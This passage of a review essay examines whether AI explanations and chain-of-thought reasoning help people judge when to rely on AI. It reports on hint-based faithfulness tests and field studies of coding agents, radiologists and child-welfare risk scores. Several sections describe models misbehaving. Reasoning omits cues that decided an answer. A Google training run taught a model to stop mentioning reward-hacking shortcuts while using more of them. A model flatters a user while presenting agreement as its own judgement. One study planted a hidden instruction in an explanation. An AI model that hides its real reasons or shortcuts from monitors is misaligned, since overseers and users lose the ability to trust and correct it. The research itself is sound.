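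Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 described the right pattern. Of the other 11, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. These 11 may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to put them into words, which is hard with abstract lines. Or they may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of what the AI did. That would be a problem for the calibrating use, since they might predict poorly on a new kind of case or without the heatmap.

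People were poor judges of how well they understood the AI. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. With 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, as did 37% with 55% overlap, although these groups could barely predict the AI. People's ratings of the explanations were also almost unrelated to how well they predicted the AI, except when the heatmaps were perfect. A user who wrongly believes they understand the AI would have no obvious reason to look for a better explanation.

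This is the best evidence so far that an explanation's accuracy about a system affects how well people can predict that system, but it has two important limits as evidence about calibrating. First, every group saw heatmaps, so it is unclear whether the badly shifted ones were useless or worse than no heatmap. Second, the AI never made a mistake, so participants could learn to predict its answers but had no errors to anticipate. The stretch of line that determined the AI's label also determined the true label, so an explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the task.

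Baer and colleagues propose that future experiments vary the two kinds of correctness separately. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" would be a suitable test case. Researchers could then remove the explanations and see whether people who had read accurate ones were better at judging when to overrule the system.

### Trust in invented explanations

Language models can produce a convincing reason for almost anything, so it would be useful to know whether people trust invented reasons as much as real ones. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with help from AI assistants. Some responses included the model's ordinary explanation of its suggestion, while others included a false explanation that the researchers had told the model to give.

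When participants rated the responses one at a time, they trusted all of them about equally, with averages close to 4 out of 5. When they compared the responses side by side, they ranked those with false explanations significantly lower. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may be able to identify misleading explanations by comparing responses but are poor at catching them in isolation, which is how people usually see them.

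That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers assumed that the model's ordinary explanations were faithful, an assumption they acknowledge may be wrong. The experiment compared explanations from a model told to explain itself with ones from a model told to lie. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, participants must have ranked the responses by plausibility, for example by noticing a reason that fitted the headline badly. Headlines also have no single right answer, and participants only reported their trust, so the results don't show whether they would have relied on the assistant more or less, on that headline or later ones.

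Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, did measure behaviour. They asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. After answering for ten songs, participants saw the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations that the researchers call bogus. The researchers made each one by picking a random line of the lyrics, telling ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asking it to write an explanation.

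The bogus explanations did not increase reliance. People in both groups switched to the AI's answer only about 8% of the time on average when it disagreed with theirs. Ten of the 40 people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven of the 40 who saw explanations. People who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, but only 31 participants filled in that questionnaire. None of these differences was significant.

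Participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, yet some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo. Nobody who commented on the explanations pointed this out, and most found them at least somewhat plausible, so it would be wrong to infer that people saw through them. People had already made up their minds about the songs, and reliance was so low that no explanation might have changed it. The study also had no group with genuine explanations, so it can't show whether faithfulness would have affected checking. It didn't test reliance on later songs.

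Another possibility is that people don't read explanations closely enough for their accuracy to matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted which university students would drop out, again seeing an AI's suggestion after their first answer. In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, even though they had all passed an ordinary attention test.

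The AI had agreed with every participant's first answer in that case. Across the experiment, people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. Spending less time is a sensible way to save effort when checking a current answer, because an explanation is unlikely to change a decision the person and the AI already agree on. It is a worse habit for learning how much to rely on the AI, because a pharmacist who skips the reasons for advice she already agrees with will miss the cases in which the system was right for a bad reason. Those cases could have warned her of its weakness before it did any harm.

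## Whether a model's chain-of-thought must be faithful

A system's stated reasons for good advice can expose a weakness only if they are the reasons that actually produced the advice. A language model's chain-of-thought is the most promising place to look for those reasons because it can influence the answer, but it can still omit something that mattered. To find out how often this happens, researchers usually introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the chain-of-thought mentions it.

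### The hint test

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches from A to C, they assume the hint changed the answer and check whether the chain-of-thought acknowledges it.

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers that changed to the hinted option

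*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing faithfulness with hints to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), who showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert swayed models without appearing in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a chain of thought can look thorough and still be incomplete. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints exploited them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

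Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases where an answer changed, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do noticeably better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

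The rates also depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In Young's main method, a Claude model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Only the remaining cases went to a panel of other models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list and rarely changed an answer.

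| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude judge) | Acknowledged (word search, then panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
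| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods produce different relative rankings, although Young writes that the rankings remain stable. The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh among the models by one and first by the other. This is probably because models often mention the professor but present the answer as the result of their own analysis. A reader of such reasoning would know that the model had seen the professor's opinion, but not that the opinion had determined its answer.

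Some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, but did not run a control with irrelevant text added. Each hint had 5,976 chances to change an answer. If models would have switched to the target answer in 3% of these anyway, that would explain about 180 changes per hint, which is about 28% of the 650 changes after the hint about an earlier conversation but only 6% of the 3,232 after the hint about the stolen key. Reasoning that omitted a hint that didn't affect the answer would still be faithful, so the low rate in the first row of the table may be partly due to these unrelated changes.

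### What the hint test misses

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, when a short text can't report everything that happened inside a model. In some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the chains that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful. They also found that a hint could change the answer by changing the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. With larger budgets for reasoning, the share of chains that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

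This is a good defence of chain-of-thought as a description of how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to calibrate their reliance on the model. The pharmacist's system left the patient's other medicines out of its explanation, so she concluded that it ignores drug interactions. If the system had considered those medicines without mentioning them, her conclusion would have been false. Anyone who draws lessons from what an explanation leaves out needs the explanation to be complete as well as accurate.

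The test also misses stated reasons that had no influence on the output, because it only finds influences that the reasoning omits. For the pharmacist, such reasons are worse than omissions. If the reasoning discussed warfarin at length when the drug had made no difference to the advice, it would persuade her that the system takes interactions into account.

Mayne and colleagues add that the test will become less informative as models improve, because it depends on hints misleading the models, and newer models are misled less often.

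In another kind of test, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on the written steps. According to Young, the results vary widely from task to task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) likewise describes a closer link between reasoning and answer on problems that take more computation. A chain that works out a child's dose from body weight may therefore be a better guide to how the model reached its answer than one that explains a yes-or-no judgement the model could have made immediately.

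### Cues in retrieved documents

In the standard test, the hint is in the user's message, but a pharmacy system would get much of its information from patient records that it looks up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

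Among answers that matched the user's preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, beyond just mentioning the preference. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

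These rates have a weakness similar to Young's. Each question had two sides, and across all the models, answers matched the user's preference in only 43–58% of the cases that counted. Many of these matches could be coincidences, in which case the model made no decision to follow the user and had none to report. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. But if evidence from tools influenced answers less than evidence in messages did, a larger share of the matches with tools would be coincidences, and part of the gap would not be due to unfaithfulness.

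Young also found a gap between the chain-of-thought and the final answer. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models were asked only to choose an option, so they had little reason to explain themselves again. Either way, users who see only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgements.

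### Training that hides reasons and training that reveals them

How faithful a chain-of-thought is depends partly on training, and developers can accidentally make it less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

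Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts left unmentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair count of the shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupling from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80.

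This was one small run, not part of any model Google released. But in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models in the opposite direction. Their method rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model would do in a different case:

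1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's own opinion, and then the same question without the cue.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the first answer and its reasoning and predicts the answer to the version without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning, for example to state that the cue influenced it, until the simulator gets the answer right.
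4. Training makes reasoning that led to right predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

The method penalises false confessions too. If the model would have given the same answer without the cue, reasoning that blames the cue leads the simulator astray. Hase and Potts score both kinds of error together:

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of harmless cues correctly cleared)

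A monitor that never reported an influence would score zero, however rare influences were.

Training raised this score for GPT-OSS-120B by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, which tested whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of influences after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to kinds of cue absent from training. Instructing models to give faithful reasoning worked much less well.

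In one example, a woman ate a doughnut that her husband had been saving and asked whether she had done wrong, adding that she thought not. The model answered no both before and after training, but only the reasoning after training showed that the answer was flattery. Before training, the reasoning mentioned her view but presented the model's agreement as its own moral judgement. After training, the model first concluded in its reasoning that she had been inconsiderate, then wrote that it would adjust the response "to align with your perspective".

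The results were much weaker when the second question differed in some other way, for example by asking about the least of something instead of the most. Simulators then became only about 2 points more accurate, and on two of the four question sets the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not its reasoning. Training also did little for cues that argued against an option. With a Qwen model, the score for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to report particular kinds of influence rather than its reasons in general.

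### What checking and calibrating require

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain-of-thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that researchers should assess its faithfulness for the decisions people will base on it. Those decisions do not always have the same requirements.

Suppose someone asks a language model whether 1,001 is prime. The model writes that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it but that 7 × 143 = 1,001, so it is not prime. The reader can multiply 7 by 143 to confirm the answer. The model may have tried each divisor in turn, or it may have remembered the product from its training data and written the other steps without using them. A valid proof confirms the answer either way, so reasoning used to check an answer has to be verifiable but does not have to show how the model found it.

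Now suppose the reader is deciding whether to rely on the model for other numbers. The reasoning suggests that it tries small primes in order, so she expects it to find that 1,003 is 17 × 59. If it only remembered a well-known product, it may call 1,003 prime. Her inference from the stated method to later cases fails if the model didn't use that method. This is the argument for Fok and Weld's view that calibrating reliance needs faithfulness more than checking an answer does. Three objections qualify this argument.

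### Readers who cannot verify the answer

Many people consult a model because they can't work out or verify the answer themselves. They can only judge whether it came from a trustworthy process, so it matters for the current decision whether the chain-of-thought describes that process truthfully.

For example, the pharmacist's system might write that it searched an interactions database and found no warning for a new drug. Suppose its advice is right 95% of the time when it has really done the search and 70% when it hasn't. If 80% of its claims to have searched are true, the advice is right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% of the time. If only 40% are true, the advice is right 80% of the time. A pharmacist who needs to be at least 85% sure to dispense the drug should accept the advice in the first case and look the drug up herself in the second.

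The objection therefore succeeds for a large share of everyday checking. But the pharmacist's reasoning here has the same form as calibrating. She needs to know how often the system is right when it follows a certain process, and she applies that general belief to this case. Whether she needs the chain-of-thought to be faithful depends less on whether the case is present or future than on whether her evidence is the content of the reasoning or the process behind it.

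Faithfulness also isn't always enough for such a reader, since a trainee may accept a false rule that the system reports truthfully. It isn't always necessary either, because a reader can learn to treat confusing reasoning as a warning sign without knowing whether the text describes what the model did. In Palod's experiment, people who found the reasoning confusing were right to be suspicious, because most of those answers were wrong.

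### Predictions that do not depend on the cause

Someone deciding how much to rely on a model needs to predict its behavior. An explanation can help with that without naming the real cause of an answer, just as a falling barometer helps predict storms without causing them. In Mayne's tests, explanations from other models provided about 90% of the benefit of a model's own explanations, even though the other models had no access to what caused its answers.

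Some researchers define faithfulness in terms of prediction, which makes predictive reasoning faithful by definition. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly calls a chain-of-thought faithful if the model behaves as its reasoning implies when the relevant facts change. If faithfulness instead means reporting the cause of the model's behaviour, the objection is correct that calibrating reliance doesn't strictly need it.

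A stated reason that differs from the real cause predicts a system's behavior only as long as the two occur together. Suppose the pharmacist's system lowers a dose whenever the patient is over 75, but always gives weak kidneys as the reason. Of her next 100 patients, 15 are over 75 and have weak kidneys, 80 are younger and have healthy kidneys, and 5 are younger and have weak kidneys. The stated reason correctly predicts what the system will do for the first 95. The last 5 need a lower dose but won't get one. She will be least watchful with these patients because she believes that the system allows for kidney disease.

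A true account of the cause would have warned her about those patients. So reasoning that misstates the cause can still be good enough for calibrating reliance if later cases resemble those where it has been predictive. Faithfulness becomes more valuable as the cases change, and the pharmacist usually can't tell in advance which coincidences will stop holding.

### Users who go by the record

People can also judge a system by its results instead of its explanations. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define reliance in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* as practical dependence on a system because it performs consistently and its outputs can be verified, whether or not anyone understands how it works. They want qualified experts to test AI predictions against established knowledge and real-world outcomes instead of trying to explain opaque models after the fact.

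The experiments on repeated use support much of this. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who learned the correct answers came to rely less on a bad advisor, while people who had only the advisor's arguments did not. If experts find and accurately describe a system's weak areas, a pharmacist can avoid relying on it there without reading its reasoning.

This shows that people can sometimes calibrate their reliance without explanations, but those who do use explanations may still need faithful ones. Explanations matter most where feedback is scarce or nobody tracks the model's weak area separately. They also matter most just after an update, when part of the old record is obsolete but reasoning from the new version is already available. Where feedback is available, it limits the harm from a misleading explanation.

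Someone checking an output needs the model's reasoning to be faithful only when she can't verify the content and has to rely on how the model reached its answer. Someone deciding how much to rely on the model in future needs reasoning that correctly predicts its behaviour on the cases she will meet, unless she already knows this from outcomes or other people's tests. That reasoning usually has to be faithful about whatever will differ between those cases and the ones she has seen. She must also know the subject well enough to recognise where the stated reasons lead to mistakes.

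### Where the omissions fall

A faithfulness rate is an average, and it can be a poor guide to how useful the reasoning is for calibrating. Suppose 20 of the pharmacist's next 100 prescriptions involve interactions, and only faithful reasoning about one of those 20 can show her that the system ignores other medicines. One system's reasoning is faithful on all the other prescriptions and on none of these. Its rate is 80%, and she learns nothing about the weakness. Another system's reasoning is faithful only 25% of the time, the rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the hint test, but the faithful cases fall at random. The chance that at least one of the 20 contains a warning is

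1 − 0.75<sup>20</sup> = 99.7%

Even if she noticed only 40% of the warnings, about the share of people who reported a missing step in Park's experiment, she would have an 88% chance of catching at least one. She would learn more from the system with the much lower average.

A low disclosure rate is a bigger problem for checking current advice than for calibrating future reliance. If she can't verify the advice and depends on the reasoning to reveal a bad influence on the prescription in front of her, then at a disclosure rate of 25% she will miss that influence three times out of four, however evenly the omissions are spread. One revealing explanation can be enough to calibrate her reliance, but it has to concern the right kind of case.

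Unfortunately, models' reasoning seems to omit some kinds of information more often than others. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning acknowledged the hint about the grader 96.4% of the time and the professor's opinion only 24.2%. A user who had seen it reliably disclose the first would have no reason to expect it to omit the second. In Google's run, the pressure on the reasoning specifically removed mentions of shortcuts, which a supervisor would most want to know about. Uneven omission can also work in the user's favour. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

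The omissions can be hard to predict. Mayne and colleagues examined which changes to a case made an explanation likely to mislead all five of their predictors. When models predicted whether breast cancer would return, such misleading explanations were 1.8 times as likely if the new patient differed in whether she had received radiation therapy. A difference in tumour malignancy, which affected the models' answers most, had no such effect. In predictions of income, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, although one might most expect explanations to omit those attributes. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

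The pharmacist needs to know how often the drug interactions cited in the system's reasoning actually determine its advice. Her supplier could estimate this by taking prescriptions on which the system advised withholding ibuprofen because of warfarin, deleting the warfarin from the patient's record, and running the system again. If the system still advises withholding ibuprofen, the interaction wasn't decisive, even though the reasoning cited it. The supplier should make the change in the record that the system retrieves, not in a typed question, since Gema's results suggest that reasoning may be less likely to mention retrieved information.

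## Evidence from surveys and deployed systems

People who use an AI system at work differ from most participants in experiments. They know the job, their mistakes can harm people, and they see the system's advice for months. They may not learn how a case turned out until much later, if ever. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. The participants were lay people in 20 of them, and most of the experiments measured reliance one interaction at a time rather than tracking how it developed.

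Field evidence fills some of these gaps, but it rarely isolates the effect of explanations. Employers don't assign explanations at random, and records of decisions seldom show whether anyone read one. *AI, Take the Wheel* points out that data on judges and physicians show patterns of reliance but not how long people spent on explanations. The tools in two of the most detailed field studies gave no explanations, but those studies show what professionals rely on instead.

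### Coding agents and automatic approval

Some of the best records of changing reliance come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands for a developer. By default, developers had to approve each action in advance, but they could switch to automatic approval and could interrupt the agent while it worked. The table compares users with different levels of experience. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

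| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise the agent differently from new users. Greater trust alone should make them interrupt it less. New users inspect each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. They rely on a general belief about what the agent can handle instead of checking every action, though they still check some of its work as it goes.

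This is plausible, but the figures don't show that anyone became more watchful. A developer who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but one who uses automatic approval has to interrupt it. The shift to automatic approval could therefore produce the whole rise by itself. Suppose sessions in both modes have the same number of turns, and people interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval. If the share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. If the gap between the modes were 10 points instead of 20, the shift would explain half of that rise.

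Anthropic mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have been adjusting the product to their preferences. There is probably also a selection effect, since people who distrusted the agent are likely to have stopped using it long before 750 sessions. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

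Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

Judging whether these users were well calibrated requires knowing whether they chose automatic approval for the tasks the agent does well. The closest figures come from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, as it should if the agent was improving. But developers can check code by running it, and Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower or take another form where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

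### Approval as habit

People may also approve actions without forming any belief about them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most commands are harmless, so this could be sensible. To check, the company paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

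The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the result is worrying for the use of explanations as checks, because the testers only needed to read the command to see that it was dangerous.

Users seem to read an agent's plans more closely, and they reject 39% of them. Reading a plan may seem more worthwhile because it covers many later actions at once. However, people can also reject a plan without finding a mistake, simply because they want something different.

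Since August 2026, new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, so later records will be weaker evidence of how much autonomy users would have chosen to give the agent.

### Radiologists and unexplained results

Radiologists can't test a diagnosis by running it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American hospital, observing more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months. Three departments each had an AI tool, the first for lung cancer, the second for breast cancer and the third for the bone age of children with delayed growth. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the tool's result, which came without reasons. In all three departments, the tool's result differed from the radiologist's judgement more often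 than not.

The lung radiologists investigated their disagreements with the tool. When it marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist accepted two of three unexpected marks and rejected the third. They regularly changed their diagnoses after seeing the tool's results, and they valued the tool highly.

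They also learned about the tool by checking its output. One radiologist said she always wanted to go back to it because "every now and then it picks up something real". She had learned this from her own second look, without explanations or hearing how her patients fared. This works only for mistakes she can recognise. If she and the tool both tended to miss the same kind of tumour, her checks would not reveal the problem.

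The breast radiologists each typically saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. They glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed most of them as false alarms. Yet some had specific beliefs about it. One thought it detected tiny calcium deposits better than she did but also marked many that didn't matter.

It is unclear whether the radiologists were right to ignore the tool, because they seldom got full information about patients' later health. In one case, a radiologist asked for more images of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged the area benign. Lebovitz and colleagues saw this happen repeatedly. Paying more attention to what the tool left unmarked might have spared some patients further tests, but nobody could be sure without long-term outcomes.

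The bone-age radiologists wanted to know which bones their tool used to estimate age. One told a colleague that they might disagree with the tool if it relied on the wrist, but neither knew whether it did. An explanation that answered this question would have helped with every later X-ray in which the wrist and fingers suggested different ages. This is the calibrating use of explanations, and the radiologists asked for it unprompted. None of the tools provided such an explanation, so it is unknown whether the radiologists would have used one well.

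The lung radiologists may also have got more from their tool because its results were easier to verify, as Fok and Weld's argument would predict. A lung scan lets a radiologist examine a suspicious spot from many angles, while a mammogram offers fewer views, and the breast radiologists had less time for each mammogram.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A technical fault in a risk-scoring program used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to a natural experiment. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. For the highest scores, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault made some of the program's inputs wrong, often zero when they should not have been, so some of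 the scores were wrong too.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in that range led to services for the family when the score had been too low, compared with 15% otherwise. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, investigating 57% of the cases that the program had wrongly placed in the top group, compared with 66% of all the cases it placed there.

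Workers could have investigated more of the underrated cases without noticing that the scores were wrong. Those cases were riskier, so someone who listened to the call, read the records and ignored the score would also have investigated more of them. But the workers did use the scores to some extent. Among cases whose correct score belonged in the top group, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the program to 71% after it. The workers seem not to have let the score replace their own judgement.

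The program displayed only a number, so the workers checked it without any explanation. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, it helped that they could still see the original records and had learned to do the job before the program existed. Workers trained after its introduction might do worse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure what effect explanations would have had. If the program had displayed its inputs, a worker might have noticed a zero where she knew the family had a history, and discovered a fault that affected many other cases. Or she might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. Feedback was unlikely to reveal the fault, since nobody visits a family whose case the worker has screened out. The comparisons also pool the whole period after the program's introduction, so they can't show whether workers learned which kinds of score to doubt.

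### Professionals who see the system's reasons

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested AICare, a system that shows its reasoning, with clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The clinicians judged it largely by whether its reasons fitted what they already knew. A chief physician distrusted it because it prioritised a blood marker that conventional knowledge would not have emphasised in that context. Another doctor lost trust when it cited a digestive disease although the patient's record showed none.

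These two reactions deserve different weight. The invented disease was clearly an error, and a good reason to doubt both the advice and the system. The unusual marker may also have been an error, or it may have been a real pattern that doctors don't know about. A doctor who trusts only familiar reasons will catch many mistakes, but she will also reject the system's advice when it is based on a real pattern that is new to her.

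One clinician learned something more useful from seeing which data AICare depended on: she noticed that it filled in missing values, and she came to doubt how it did so. That doubt applies to any later patient with incomplete records. This is a rare field example of someone learning where a system might fail from its explanations, but the evidence is a single remark, and nobody measured whether she relied on the system less for such patients.

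Other interviews mostly record growing confidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), one expert who tried a prototype said the explanations had improved trust, and another felt a little more confident by the third use. These experts may have learned when to trust the advice, or only how to read the screen. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues of logistics professionals who were long-time users of an AI planning tool. They came to trust it although they knew it was imperfect, and their trust depended on its transparency and consistency as well as its performance. That trust could reflect good calibration or resignation, and we can't distinguish the two from interviews alone.

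### Stated trust and observed reliance

Surveys reach more people than field observation, but they record what people say about their reliance. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61.3% of developers said they relied on AI tools more than when they first adopted them, and 14.5% said they relied on them less. Those answers could reflect better tools, greater skill or growing carelessness.

What people say can also seem to conflict with what they do. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) concludes that experienced developers keep control of coding agents and do not simply trust the code. Yet Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told the agent to run commands without asking. Both findings can be true because a developer may skip the requests but still review the finished code, and not every user is an experienced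 professional.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had about 300 people predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Half the participants also saw the three facts that best supported each of the AI's predictions. Nobody learned the correct answers until the end. Participants then filled in a standard trust questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5.

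The correlation between stated trust and agreement with the AI was 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. Among participants who answered before seeing the advice, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer when the two differed was also 0.25. This second measure excludes cases where people agreed with the AI because they already had the same idea, which could be part of the reason trust predicted agreement so weakly.

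Explanations raised reported trust among people who answered before seeing the advice (3.34 with explanations, 3.20 without) but lowered it among people who saw the advice immediately (3.09 with, 3.25 without). Explanations had no detectable effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, but answering first raised the odds of accepting it by about 60%. This is evidence against the concern that experiments in which people answer both before and after seeing the advice underestimate overreliance.

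The experiment couldn't test whether explanations help people judge when to rely on the AI in future. Spillner and colleagues chose the AI's mistakes at random and generated the explanations by a separate rule, so, as they acknowledge, the explanations could not reveal any systematic weakness.

*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, which includes an experiment with four sessions over two weeks, found that trust and reliance are related but change differently over time. A monthly questionnaire about trust would therefore be a poor substitute for records of what people did.

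### What a questionnaire can measure

Even if stated trust predicted reliance perfectly, that would not show that either was appropriate. Average trust in Spillner's experiment was 3.22 out of 5, for a system that was right 73% of the time. We can't tell whether that was too high or too low, because a point on the trust scale doesn't correspond to any rate of accuracy. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

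When explanations raise people's trust in an AI, that is an improvement only if they trusted it too little before. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who made loan decisions with AI gave it an average trust rating of 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. The same people rated both a good system and a bad one, which makes the ratings more informative because researchers can see whether the better system gets the higher rating.

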